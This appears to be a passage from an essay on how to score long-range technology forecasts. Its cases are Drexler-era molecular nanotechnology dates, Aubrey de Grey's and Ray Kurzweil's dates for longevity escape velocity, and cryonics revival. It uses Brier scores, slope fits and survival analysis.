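Drexler's earlier dates came with more reservations than people remember. In *Nanotechnology*, an interview for a computer magazine, Eisenhart (1992) asked him whether he expected results in two, five or twenty years. A crude molecular manipulator seemed to Drexler a few months' work, and turning it into a capable tool might take five years. Using that tool to build machines with about a hundred moving parts, which would then do construction themselves, would take several more years. Advanced molecular manufacturing might follow after another five. The total was fifteen years, or 2007, but he told Eisenhart that he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number".

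He was right not to, because this is the planning fallacy in a pure form: the total assumes that none of the stages overruns.

The same year, at a Senate hearing, Al Gore asked Drexler what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support biotechnology had enjoyed. Drexler said he didn't know how to calculate the progress of a research programme, then gave his usual answer that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major applications. Ten years later the weekly paper Creative Loafing reported that in 1992 Drexler had predicted large-scale applications by 2007, leaving out both the funding condition and his uncertainty. Scoring the newspaper's version would mean scoring a firmer prediction than Drexler made.

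Other statements are too vague to score even in the original. Platt (1993), in *Nanotech*, reported the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's view that with the right decisions "real results" could come in maybe twenty years. "Real results" could mean almost anything, and nobody can say whether society made the right decisions. *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with two co-authors in 1991, sets out scenarios for the rise of nanotechnology in "perhaps, the next ten to twenty years" (Foresight Institute, chapter *Policy and Prospects*). These scenarios describe what might happen, so the rule against scoring thought experiments excludes them.

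Drexler made a prediction in 1993, recorded in an Elon University database, that is easier to check but concerns a different event. He expected miniaturisation to shrink computing devices to molecular size around 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers "could fit in your pocket". A good phone in 2015 had roughly the computing power of one, which was impressive progress but fell short of his prediction by a factor of about a million.

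In October 1994, Drexler gave a talk to Foresight's supporters, which Vetter (1994) wrote up in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*. He offered two estimates and called both conservative. People relying on nanotechnology should plan on twenty years, and people who feared that a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. This is sensible advice, because being wrong has different consequences in the two cases, but it leaves two dates to score for one event. The twenty-year figure is fairer to score, since Drexler meant it as the safe assumption for people who needed the technology to exist.

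### Scoring "likely" and "almost certainly"

In his 2002 essay, Phoenix stated how confident he was in each date. He thought an assembler was possible in less than ten years, likely in fifteen, and almost certain within thirty. He had also written that nobody could give a sensible timeline, because the date depended more on politics than on technology. He thought that if no one tried to build an assembler, it might not be built until doing so was easy enough for a PhD thesis.

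At the end of that year Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that urged governments to start preparing at once. Its dates were much earlier than Phoenix's own forecast, which had put near-certainty at 2032. Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, wrote that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, was likely to arrive by 2015 and would almost certainly exist by 2020. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, admitted that without urgency the Center's other positions might be "only of academic interest". This is a reason to record a forecast's purpose, though it doesn't prove that the purpose shaped the dates.

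By 2008 the Center had moved every date about five years later, placing near-certainty between 2020 and 2025. Treder presented this change as part of a convergence with mainstream scientists, who by his account had gone from "never" to perhaps around 2030. The mainstream did better on the dates alone, since all of the Center's dates have passed and 2030 is still ahead.

Words such as "likely" can be scored if the scorer first turns them into numbers. Suppose "might" means 30%, "likely" 70% and "almost certainly" 95%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect. For the Center's forecasts of 2005 the scores are:

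0.30² = 0.09 for 2010

0.70² = 0.49 for 2015

0.95² ≈ 0.90 for 2020

The average score is about 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from "almost certainly", and that would still be true if the scorer had read the phrase as 90% instead of 95%. A forecaster who says "might" and is wrong is penalized very little, so it matters to record the word along with the year.

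Two later forecasts come from people outside this circle or at its edge. In a 2018 post, the Foresight Institute recalled that in 2005 Ray Kurzweil had called 2025 the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to debut. The post also described a 2013 essay in which the science historian James Burke imagined that everyone would own a self-copying "nano-fabricator" by 2042. The post's author wondered whether the technology always appears to be about 20 years away.

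The forecasts that name a scorable event look like this, with the far end taken wherever the forecaster gave a range:

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date | Horizon (years) | Minimum lateness in 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992 | Advanced molecular manufacturing | 2007 | 15 | 19 |
| Drexler, 1994 | Nanotechnology, for those relying on it | 2014 | 20 | 12 |
| Phoenix, 2002 | Self-copying assembler, "likely" | 2017 | 15 | 9 |
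| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2005 | Molecular manufacturing, "likely" | 2015 | 10 | 11 |
| The same, revised by 2008 | Molecular manufacturing, "more plausibly" | 2020 | 12 | 6 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Debut of advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | 20 | 1 |
| Burke, 2013 | A nano-fabricator for everyone | 2042 | 29 | Not yet due |

The horizons cluster between 10 and 20 years whether the forecaster was writing in 1992 or 2008. Later forecasters had less time to be wrong, so the small figures near the bottom don't mean that they were better.

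Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical nanorobots who works with Merkle, made a forecast that is hard to place in such a table. Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory* quotes his statement that "perhaps by the 2020s" molecular manufacturing "may begin to enable" the construction of complex medical nanorobots. The decade has three years left after 2026, but because Freitas qualified the forecast with "perhaps", "may" and "begin", it is hard to say what outcome would prove it wrong in 2030.

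Freitas also gave a much better forecast, which was conditional. In an estimate published by the Lifeboat Foundation, he predicted that an ideal research effort would produce a simple desktop nanofactory in its sixteenth year, at a total cost of around $900 million. The effort would cost $1–5 million a year for five years, $20–50 million a year for the next six, and then about $100 million a year. He added that it could easily take twice as long. Nobody has funded such an effort, so the forecast remains untested.

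### What laboratories can do in 2026

Physicists have moved single atoms with a microscope since Don Eigler spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms in 1990. They can now remove individual hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps, which is one way to make parts for a quantum computer. Chemists fold DNA into shapes of their own design. Biologists design proteins that don't exist in nature, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry partly rewarded that work. Drexler proposed protein design as a first step towards molecular machines in 1981, when many people thought it was impossible.

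Open Philanthropy explains that DNA origami and probe microscopes don't count as molecular manufacturing because they don't allow people to program the manufacture of objects large enough to see. Building with a probe is also extremely slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a probe placing a million atoms a second, far faster than any real one, would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram. Drexler always proposed to solve this with vast numbers of machines working in parallel, but nobody has built one.

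People who still want to build molecular nanotechnology are mostly at the proposal stage. Drexler presented possible routes to it at a US Department of Energy workshop in August 2015. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found little explicit academic interest in the goal, although the fields that might lead to it were active. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) came out of a two-day workshop where participants proposed basic designs, including a "molecular printer" that would position molecular blocks one by one.

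Freitas and Merkle did not publish a full development plan for a diamond-based nanofactory until 2025, in a report they had first dated 2008. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the introduction to their research network, calls the report the first known attempt at a comprehensive plan for building a nanofactory. The initial practical goal was a controlled demonstration of the basic step, in which a tool uses mechanical force to add atoms to a diamond structure. On average, the *Wired* panel had expected the whole assembler fourteen years before the plan appeared.

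### Why the assembler hasn't come

One possible explanation is that Smalley was right and the machine can't work, in which case the forecasters were wrong about more than the date. He was more confident than the evidence justified, but the evidence against him is also weak. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and found calculations of how well such systems might perform, but no experiments that would support a reliable prediction of feasibility. It recommended doing the experiments. The following year, Freitas and Merkle's group finished a computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for building diamond structures. That study casts some doubt on Smalley's "very, very short list", but it only simulated the reactions.

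Even a proof that the assembler is possible would have been a poor basis for predicting when it would arrive. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepts much of Drexler's engineering but points out that it gives little indication of how fast the technology will develop. The same physics is consistent with technology growing steadily for another few centuries before it reaches the limits Drexler described. Many enthusiasts seem to have concluded that assemblers were twenty years away just because no law of nature forbids them.

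Advocates prefer to blame a lack of funding. The United States set up a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President Bush requested $710 million for it for 2003. According to the Foresight Institute, none of the money went directly to molecular manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle's network valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The ten-year total of about $3.8 million is roughly 0.4% of the $900 million in Freitas's estimate.

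This is a good defence of Freitas, who stated the condition, and of Drexler's answer to Gore. It is a weaker defence of anyone who simply named a year, because predicting when a machine will exist partly means predicting whether anyone will pay for it. Funders also had a reason to hold back. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) quotes the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who thought enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists learned more about building at this scale. Funding might not have been enough, either. Drexler told Eisenhart about a five-year Japanese project whose stated aims included intelligent, self-repairing molecular systems. It ended without producing them, though he thought the ambition had pointed the researchers in a useful direction.

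The lack of intermediate products explains more, partly because it helps explain the lack of money. Drexler had expected each product to pay for the next, as each generation of computer chips had done. In 1992 he told Eisenhart that the sequence would start with a better microscope for drug companies, which investors could fund for a few million dollars. Next would come a molecular device that reads DNA as the strand passes through it, and then memory chips with molecular storage.

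Customers did want these things, but they bought versions made without an assembler. Since the mid-2010s, Oxford Nanopore has sold a machine that reads DNA as it threads through a protein pore, very much as Drexler imagined. Chip makers kept shrinking their circuits by the old methods. Companies put their profits into better sequencing and better chips, and none had to build a machine with a hundred molecular moving parts to make its next sale. In a similar fictional scenario from Nanowerk's *Nano Tomorrows*, practical successes at the nanoscale came so fast that the original goal "fell by the wayside".

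How much the missed dates count against AGI forecasts depends on why the assembler has not been built. If it is impossible, that is a reason to be wary of designs that exist only on paper. If the intermediate products had no buyers to fund further work, the comparison with AI is weaker, because companies already sell AI systems that fall short of AGI and use the income to build better ones.

At the 1994 meeting, sceptics reminded Drexler of similar promises about AI and fusion power. According to Vetter, he replied that those fields still had fundamental scientific questions to answer, such as "what is intelligence anyway?", whereas nanotechnology needed only engineering. Thirty-two years later, AI has come much further than the assembler, even though there is still no agreement on what intelligence is.

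## Tracking forecasts that are revised: radical life extension

Most of the nanotechnology forecasters named a year once or twice. For twenty years, Aubrey de Grey, an English biologist of ageing, has repeatedly predicted in public when the same event will happen, so we can see how his forecast has changed.

The forecast event is longevity escape velocity. De Grey sees ageing as seven kinds of accumulated damage, like wear in a car. A therapy that repaired some of the damage would keep people alive while researchers learned to repair more. In *Escape Velocity* (2004) he sided with Leon Kass, a bioethicist alarmed by life extension, against scientists who expected a gain of perhaps 30% at most. Kass had argued that a modest success often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected.

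### Measuring how a date moves

To follow one forecaster, list every dated statement about the event. Plot the year named against the year of the statement, and fit a straight line:

date = c + s × (year of statement)

The constant c sets the height of the line. The slope s is the number of years the predicted date moves for each year that passes. Someone who says "2045" in 2005 and again in 2025 has a slope of 0. Someone who always says "twenty years from now" has a slope of 1, which is the constant-horizon pattern that critics also allege in AI forecasts. A slope below 0 means the predicted date is getting earlier, so the forecaster is growing more optimistic.

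If the slope is between 0 and 1, the date slips but the calendar still gains on it. Suppose the horizon today is h years. After t more years the date has moved s × t years later, so the calendar catches it when

h + s × t = t, which gives t = h ÷ (1 − s).

With a horizon of 12 years and a slope of 0.5, it takes 24 years to reach the forecast date. The formula assumes that the forecaster keeps revising the date at the same rate, and it does not show whether the technology will exist by then.

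A forecaster can honestly produce a slope of 1. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance each year, the even-odds date stays about 13.5 years away until the breakthrough comes. But if a forecaster claims to be working through a known list of problems, as de Grey does, the horizon should shrink.

### De Grey's dates for escape velocity

De Grey nearly always gives the date by which he thinks the chance is 50%, which makes his statements unusually easy to compare. At a conference in 2006 he said 25 or 30 years, according to IEET's *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007). By 2016 he was saying 20 to 25 years, in an interview quoted in *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey* on Fight Aging!, a news site that supports his research.

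In February 2019, Aubrey de Grey cut his estimate from 20 years to 18 because the different kinds of damage seemed to influence one another more than researchers had thought, so repairing one might help with others, according to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*. Two months later he said "by 2035 or so" in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation*. In a March 2021 statement quoted in the encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity*, he named 2036 as the year after which people on the latest therapies would "never suffer from age-related ill-health at any age".

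De Grey's figure was 12–15 years in March 2024, according to Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years or More*. In True Life Podcast's *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, recorded in 2025, a listener attributed 10–15 years to him, and he answered without correcting it. He gave 12–15 years again in an interview with the broadcaster Peter McCormack, which is undated but was online by August 2026. The table counts the interview as a 2026 statement and uses the midpoint of each range.

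| Statement | What he said | Date | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 25 or 30 years | 2033.5 | 27.5 |
| 2016 | 20–25 years | 2038.5 | 22.5 |
| February 2019 | 18 years | 2037 | 18 |
| April 2019 | "by 2035 or so" | 2035 | 16 |
| March 2021 | 2036 | 2036 | 15 |
| March 2024 | 12–15 years | 2037.5 | 13.5 |
| 2025 | 10–15 years | 2037.5 | 12.5 |
| 2026 | 12–15 years | 2039.5 | 13.5 |

The least-squares line through these eight points is

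date = 2033.9 + 0.22 × (years since 2006).

His predicted date has slipped by about four years in twenty. Both his critics and his admirers have described this inaccurately. In 2016 a reader of Fight Aging! complained that he had been saying "25 years" for at least a decade, which would be a slope of 1, or one year of slippage per year. When he cut his estimate to 18 years in 2019, another reader wrote that he "has never moved his dates before" and had always said 20 years. But if he had always said 20 years, the date would have moved every year. Even the 2019 cut put escape velocity in 2037, later than the date he gave in 2006.

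Eight points from one man can't give a precise slope. The 2006 statement accounts for 63% of the spread along the horizontal axis, and without it the slope falls to 0.14. Leaving out the undated McCormack interview gives 0.18. Using the near end of every range gives 0.26, and the far end gives 0.17. The two statements from 2019, made two months apart, differ by two years, which is half of the total slippage. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.4, and even that assumes his statements are independent, though he was often repeating himself.

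That is still enough to reject a slope of 1 over the full twenty years. His recent record looks worse. The slope from 2021 to 2026 is 0.61, though that is based on only four points, and the horizon has hardly shrunk since 2024.

A low slope shows that a forecaster is consistent but not that he is accurate. De Grey could keep saying 2036 until 2035 and be wrong by a century. In 2016 he himself saw at least a 10% chance that escape velocity would take another 100 years. If 2036 passes without it, the forecast he made in 2021, which gave it a 50% chance by then, will get a Brier score of 0.25.

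### The mouse that was due first

An intermediate goal of de Grey's plan is robust mouse rejuvenation, a large extension of life in mice that are already middle-aged when treatment starts. He expects success in mice to persuade the public to pay for the work in people. In his first TED talk, in 2005, he reportedly gave a 90% chance of reaching this goal in ten years with enough money. In February 2025, he thought it was within three years, according to *#18 Aubrey de Grey* (Ottsjö, 2025).

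The mouse date has moved from 2015 to 2028, a slope of 0.65, while the human date has moved by about four years. The time he allows between the mice and the people has therefore roughly halved, from 18.5 years to 9.5. It may have shortened because start-ups now work on all seven kinds of damage, and because the interactions he cited in 2019 would help in people too. But a forecaster whose first milestone is 13 years late would normally move the final date by a similar amount, so I would want separate evidence before accepting the shorter gap.

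### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil has dated escape velocity less often. In 2018 he expected it in 10–12 years, or 2028–2030. The investment newsletter Everlife Capital reports that in 2024 he gave a range of 2029–2035 in *The Economist*. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he expected it around 2032. The midpoints of these forecasts are 2029, 2032 and 2032, which give a slope of 0.40.

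Three data points are too few for a reliable fit. In April 2016, a reader of Fight Aging! vaguely recalled Kurzweil saying that radical life extension would happen "in the next decade". If we enter that as 2026, the slope jumps to 0.57. The fit shouldn't change that much because of one remark of doubtful origin, which is a good reason to leave out second-hand statements.

The two men's dates also rest on different views of AI. Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects AI to search millions of possible treatments and simulate biology, while de Grey told McCormack that AI can't replace the missing experiments. If Kurzweil's AI dates slip and his longevity date slips with them, that should count as one mistake. If AI arrives on his schedule but escape velocity doesn't, he was wrong about medicine. Another Fight Aging! reader estimated that a treatment takes about 15 years to get from the laboratory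 to the market, mostly because of clinical trials that even a very powerful AI couldn't speed up. At that pace, a treatment on sale in 2032 would have left the laboratory in 2017.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

The 2005 mouse forecast assumed $100 million a year in philanthropic funding. Whether the field received that much is disputed. *Why the outside view suggests that longevity escape velocity is a long time away*, a 2021 LessWrong post, quotes a Reddit critic who argued that the field's total funding was by then well above $100 million a year, even if not all of it was philanthropic. Yet the best result, he said, was a 25% increase in the average lifespan of mice, from drugs that kill worn-out "senescent" cells. He judged de Grey too optimistic by at least three or four decades.

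A defender replied that nobody can refute a conditional forecast by changing its condition. De Grey had meant $100 million for his own programme, SENS, which was getting a twentieth of that.

A third possibility is that the ten years began only when funding arrived, because the forecast assumed ten years of funding. National Geographic dates the arrival of Altos Labs, the giant of the industry, to 2022. If private funding counts and the ten years began then, the predicted result in mice is due in 2032.

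| Reading | Was the condition met? | Deadline | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending on ageing counts, from 2005 | Yes | 2015 | Wrong (Brier score 0.81) |
| Only philanthropy for SENS counts | No | None | No score |
| Private money counts, from 2022 | Yes | 2032 | Not yet due |

The defender reads the words more accurately, but the defence creates a problem for de Grey's other forecast. In 2006 he made escape velocity "subject to good funding in the next ten years", and that funding didn't come either. If the date depended on the money, it should have slipped by ten years over that decade, but it slipped by five. The editor of Fight Aging!, who writes as "Reason", explained in 2016 that progress elsewhere had reduced the amount SENS needed, and a reader gave the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. That is plausible, but it relies on outside research to bring the human date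 closer, after the defenders had refused to count such research towards the mouse forecast.

A fair rule is to quote the forecaster's condition exactly, including who must receive the money and for how long, and to leave the forecast unscored if the condition wasn't met. Unscored forecasts shouldn't be counted as successes. Where people dispute the condition, a scorer should publish the score under each reading.

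The scorer should also ask what the forecast implied for someone who didn't control the funding. Suppose a listener in 2005 gave the money a 20% chance of arriving, and gave the mice a 10% chance without it. The chance of success by 2015 was then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A forecast of 90% for a donor was a forecast of 26% for everybody else. Anyone planning a retirement needed the second number.

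De Grey openly links his dates to fundraising. In Green Prophet's *Why Scientists Don't Make Predictions*, he defends forecasts that give a 50% chance of a certain amount of progress for a certain amount of money, because donors won't fund someone who refuses to say when. He thinks other researchers avoid dates because the colleagues who review their grant applications could call a date irresponsible. If he is right, the public record over-represents people who depend on donations. In a 2018 interview, the biologist Judith Campisi, who advised his foundation, said that he wore one hat to raise funds and another to talk to scientists, and that when wearing the second he didn't really believe anyone would live to 1,000. Her remark concerns that claim, his most famous, rather than his 50% dates, which he has usually presented as very uncertain.

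### Older dates, and the sceptics' own

Earlier forecasts of life extension were no more accurate than de Grey's. Many researchers in the first half of the twentieth century thought that a lifespan of about 100 years was a short-term goal, and 150–200 years a long-term one. In 1987 the cryonics researcher Mike Darwin and his co-authors published a more detailed set of predictions, which Fight Aging!'s *Overestimating the Near Future* reviewed in 2011. They expected drugs that rejuvenate the brain by the early years of the new century. If we read that as 2005, they were forecasting 18 years ahead, and the prediction is already at least 21 years late. They also expected animal organ transplants to be fairly common by the late 1990s. That prediction is coming true late, as surgeons have since put pig kidneys into a small number of living patients.

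Darwin replied that rereading the list was "a profoundly depressing experience". His own field had fared worst. In 1999 his group had announced that, with drugs and mild cooling, dogs could recover fully after 16 minutes without a heartbeat. More than a decade later, doctors still had no approved drug for that kind of brain injury. The review attributed this to regulation, which may well have slowed progress, but many treatments that work in animals fail in people.

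Sceptics have made dated forecasts as well. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. The demographer Jay Olshansky disagreed, and each put $150 into a fund that will go to the winner or his heirs in 2150. They doubled the stakes in 2016. The bet fixes both men's forecasts, so each has a slope of 0. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest documented life, but the bet isn't due for another 124 years. It also tests a much weaker claim than escape velocity, because a single healthy 150-year-old would win it for Austad even if everyone else still died at 85.

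Olshansky's evidence about whole populations is stronger. In 2024 he and three colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, which covers the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy at birth in rich countries had risen by about 30 years over the twentieth century, or 0.3 years per year. In the longest-lived populations it rose by about 6.5 years over the study period, or 0.22 years per year, and the gains were slowing. To reach escape velocity, life expectancy would have to rise by a full year every year. Olshansky's group thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would ever live to 100, unless medicine could slow ageing.

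Demographers who predict limits to life expectancy also have a poor record. Like the enthusiasts, they were too confident, but they expected too little improvement. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that populations had exceeded the ceilings experts proposed, on average about five years after each was published.

The usual reply to Olshansky is that past death rates can't rule out a new kind of therapy. This is correct, and he concedes it with his "unless". Nobody in the data had received a treatment that repairs ageing, so the figures to 2019 would look much the same whether such a treatment arrived in 2036 or 2136. In an interview with The Good Men Project, de Grey points out that people in 1900 thought powered flight was impossible, yet it came three years later, about 400 years after Leonardo drew it.

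The trend does count against anyone who expects ordinary medical progress to be enough. The reply also means that de Grey can't use the trend to support his date, which has to rest on laboratory results.

### Mice and people in 2026

The best test of de Grey's approach is his own. His present organisation, the LEV Foundation, treated 1,000 mice from about 19 months of age, when they were roughly equivalent to people of 60. The goal is 12 extra months of both average and maximum life, in mice that normally live about 30 months. Some groups received all four treatments, some received one or three, and control groups received none:

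- rapamycin, a drug that mimics some effects of eating less
- a drug against senescent cells
- a gene therapy that lengthens the protective ends of chromosomes
- stem cells from young donors

The last mouse died in February 2025. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the result a "qualified win" because the combination raised average lifespan but didn't radically extend the maximum. In a talk also called *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* (2025), de Grey put the gain at about four months, a third of the goal. Rapamycin alone can produce a gain of that size. In females, it did nearly as well as all four treatments together, and the group that received everything except rapamycin did well for a year before its survival fell to match the controls'. But in males, the full combination beat rapamycin for most of the study.

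This is a problem for the human forecast, because de Grey himself doesn't expect rapamycin to do much for people. Eating less extends life a good deal in short-lived animals but very little in long-lived ones, and he thinks drugs that imitate it have the same weakness. He expects damage repair to carry over to humans better, but the effect of repair was what faded. The foundation thinks one dose was too few. *Inflated expectations*, a 2024 critique of the field, raises a more general doubt about whether human ageing is as easy to alter as ageing in short-lived animals.

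Other results have the same limitation. NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* (2026) reports that the weight-loss drug semaglutide extended life in older, healthy mice, largely by reproducing the benefits of eating less. De Grey wrote in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything* that no treatment begun in middle age had come close to giving normal mice an extra year. His next study would give eight treatments to 2,000 mice and cost $5–6 million. LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* (2025) projected a start around the middle of 2026 and significant results in 2028, when his latest mouse forecast also falls due.

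There are fewer results to report in people. In April 2026, doctors in a trial injected ER-100, a treatment meant to return old cells to a younger state, into a glaucoma patient's eye. Alex Zhavoronkov, whose company Insilico uses AI to find drugs, says that no drug has been clinically proven to extend life. He told Negrin Ochoa, for *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (2026), that the company's lung drug had lowered patients' "biological age" by as much as six years. Software estimates this figure from proteins in the blood. Proving that the drug slows ageing would take another decade, if regulators approve it at all.

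That delay makes escape velocity hard to score even if it arrives. According to Fight Aging!, doctors will need ten to twenty years of use to learn how a combination of therapies affects human lifespan, and Kurzweil thinks we will reach escape velocity before we realise it. In 2036 de Grey could say that it had arrived and that proof would follow, and nobody could show that he was wrong. One reader of the site wanted forecasters to predict something measurable instead, such as an American life expectancy of 102 by 2035.

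## Handling dates that have not arrived: cryonics revival and mind uploading

De Grey's forecasts will come due within about fifteen years. Many forecasts of cryonics revival and mind uploading reach much further ahead, and some have no date. If a scorer sets those aside and counts only predictions whose dates have passed, every predicted arrival of a technology that nobody has built yet will count as a failure.

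### Why every resolved prediction has failed

Suppose that in 1990 ten people predicted that the first mind upload would happen in 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015, 2020, 2025, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2090, respectively. A prediction counts as right if somebody has uploaded a mind by the end of the predicted year. As of December 2026, the deadlines for six predictions have passed and all six predictions were wrong, so a critic could report a failure rate of 100%.

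The critic could only have counted six failures out of six, because a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist yet can fail or remain open, but it can't succeed. The count would be the same whether the first upload comes in 2027 or never.

The six failures also rest on a single fact, that nobody has uploaded a mind yet. If fifty more people had predicted 2010, the critic would have 56 failures but know no more about when uploading will arrive. An enthusiast who points out that nobody has refuted the other four predictions makes the opposite mistake, since they have survived only because their dates have not arrived.

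Using the whole list, a scorer can publish a weaker claim today, that the final failure rate will be between 60% and 100%. Six of the ten people were definitely too early. If the first upload happens in 2027, the other four will be right and the rate will be 60%. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2090, the rate will be 100%.

### Keeping the open predictions in the analysis

Medical researchers have the same problem when a five-year trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, only that it is more than five years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, keeps each patient in the calculation for as long as the researchers followed them.

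For predictions, the waiting time is the number of years until the technology arrives. Dividing it by the horizon makes long and short predictions comparable:

delay ratio = years from prediction to arrival ÷ horizon

A ratio of 1 means the technology came on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as predicted. If the technology has not arrived, the years waited so far give a minimum ratio. The *Wired* panel of 1995 expected to wait 16 years on average for an assembler and has waited 31, so its ratio is at least 1.9. A prediction made in 2006 for 2046 has a ratio of at least 0.5 and is not yet due.

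The method needs predictions about several technologies, including some that have arrived. Ten predictions about one technology that has not arrived don't help, because they all share one unknown arrival date. Suppose we have one prediction for each of ten technologies. Four have arrived, with ratios of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The other six have not, and their minimum ratios are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.5.

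Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to combine such data in 1958. The analyst takes the arrivals in order. At each one, the analyst counts the machines whose records reach that ratio and calculates the fraction that had still not arrived afterwards. A machine whose record ends before it arrives drops out of the count at that point and is not treated as an arrival.

| Delay ratio | Machines still in the count | Fraction still missing afterwards | Estimated share of all machines still missing |
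|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 1.2 | 5 | 4/5 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3/4 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1/2 | 26% |

Each percentage is the one above it multiplied by the new fraction. The share of machines still missing falls below half at a ratio of 2.0, so the typical machine in this example takes about twice as long as predicted. Averaging the ratios of only the four machines that arrived would give 1.4.

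The method assumes that the machines that drop out would have done about as well as those that stay in. That may be false here, because predictions with distant dates drop out at the lowest ratios, and people who name distant dates may be more careful than people who name near ones. The last step also depends on only two machines, and the calculation does not show whether the remaining quarter will ever arrive.

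### Cryonics forecasts, with and without dates

Ettinger based *The Prospect of Immortality* on the expectation that medicine would eventually repair almost any damage to the body, including damage from freezing and old age. He wrote that people in the future would manage this "sooner or later". He didn't need to give a date, because a body in liquid nitrogen hardly changes. Ettinger died in 2011 at 92, and the Cryonics Institute, which he had founded, froze his body.

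Later writers mostly argued about whether revival was possible. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) traces the proposals back to a 1969 conference paper by Jerome White, who wanted artificial viruses to carry repair instructions into damaged cells. In 1994 Ralph Merkle described how molecular machines could take a frozen brain apart, work out the repairs and put it back together. His argument is about physics and would hold even if the machines took 500 years to arrive. Robert Freitas's 2022 plan would clear out the blood vessels, scan the tissue from inside them and send in nanorobots to replace damaged molecules, so any date for it depends on when somebody can make the nanorobots.

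The people who did give dates allowed plenty of time. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician who wrote for the cryonics organisation Alcor's magazine, called his 1988 article on the subject *24th Century Medicine*. Dennis Kowalski, the president of the Cryonics Institute, said in 2018 that revival should be doable within a hundred years and might take as few as ten. Andrew McKenzie, who works for a non-profit brain preservation organisation, expects mind uploading to be the first method of revival. His *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse* (2025) gives 2125 as a reasonable estimate for it.

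Ettinger and Merkle made their case without giving a year, and Donaldson, Kowalski and McKenzie gave dates that extend beyond their own natural lives, though Kowalski's range begins within his. Five well-known people are not a systematic sample, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who hopes to outlive ageing needs the treatment to arrive before they die, whereas someone who plans to be frozen needs only good preservation by then. Under the motive argument, cryonicists therefore have little reason to predict an early revival.

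A later revival date makes revival less likely, because somebody has to keep the patient cold until then. Of the people frozen up to 1973, only James Bedford is still in storage. If a cryonics organisation has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a less than 3% chance of lasting from 1988 to the middle of the 24th century.

### What practitioners expect

Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and his co-authors surveyed people who work in biostasis. They invited 46 people and 22 answered, most of them researchers. For several milestones, each respondent gave the periods by which they thought success was 50% and 90% likely. The table shows how many respondents thought success was at least 50% or 90% likely by the end of a given year.

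| Milestone | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring preserved throughout donated human brains, using aldehydes | All by 2040 | 79% by 2050 |
| The same without aldehydes | 67% by 2050, all by 2070 | 55% by 2070 |
| Laboratory animal frozen and returned to lasting health | 55% by 2050 | 50% by 2100 |
| Human patient frozen and returned to lasting health | 79% by 2100 | 30% by 2100 |

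Aldehydes are chemicals that preserve tissue structure very well by bonding the tissue's molecules together. In 2018 a company won a prize for using them to preserve the wiring of a whole pig brain. But no current technology can undo the bonds, so the respondents' dates for revival by rewarming apply only to freezing without aldehydes.

A scorer could easily misjudge the milestone for animals. The question used the phrase "a whole laboratory animal", and researchers had already frozen and revived nematode worms, so on a literal reading the milestone had been reached before anyone answered. McKenzie and colleagues concede that they should have written "mammal", and think most respondents understood it that way.

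Another question was when a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration would first approve a biostasis procedure. Twelve people gave a period, two said never and eight were unsure. Of the twelve, five (42%) expected approval by 2060. The two who said never should also be counted, as if they had given a date later than all others, which lowers the share to 36%. A median can include such answers if they are fewer than half of the total, but an average has to leave them out.

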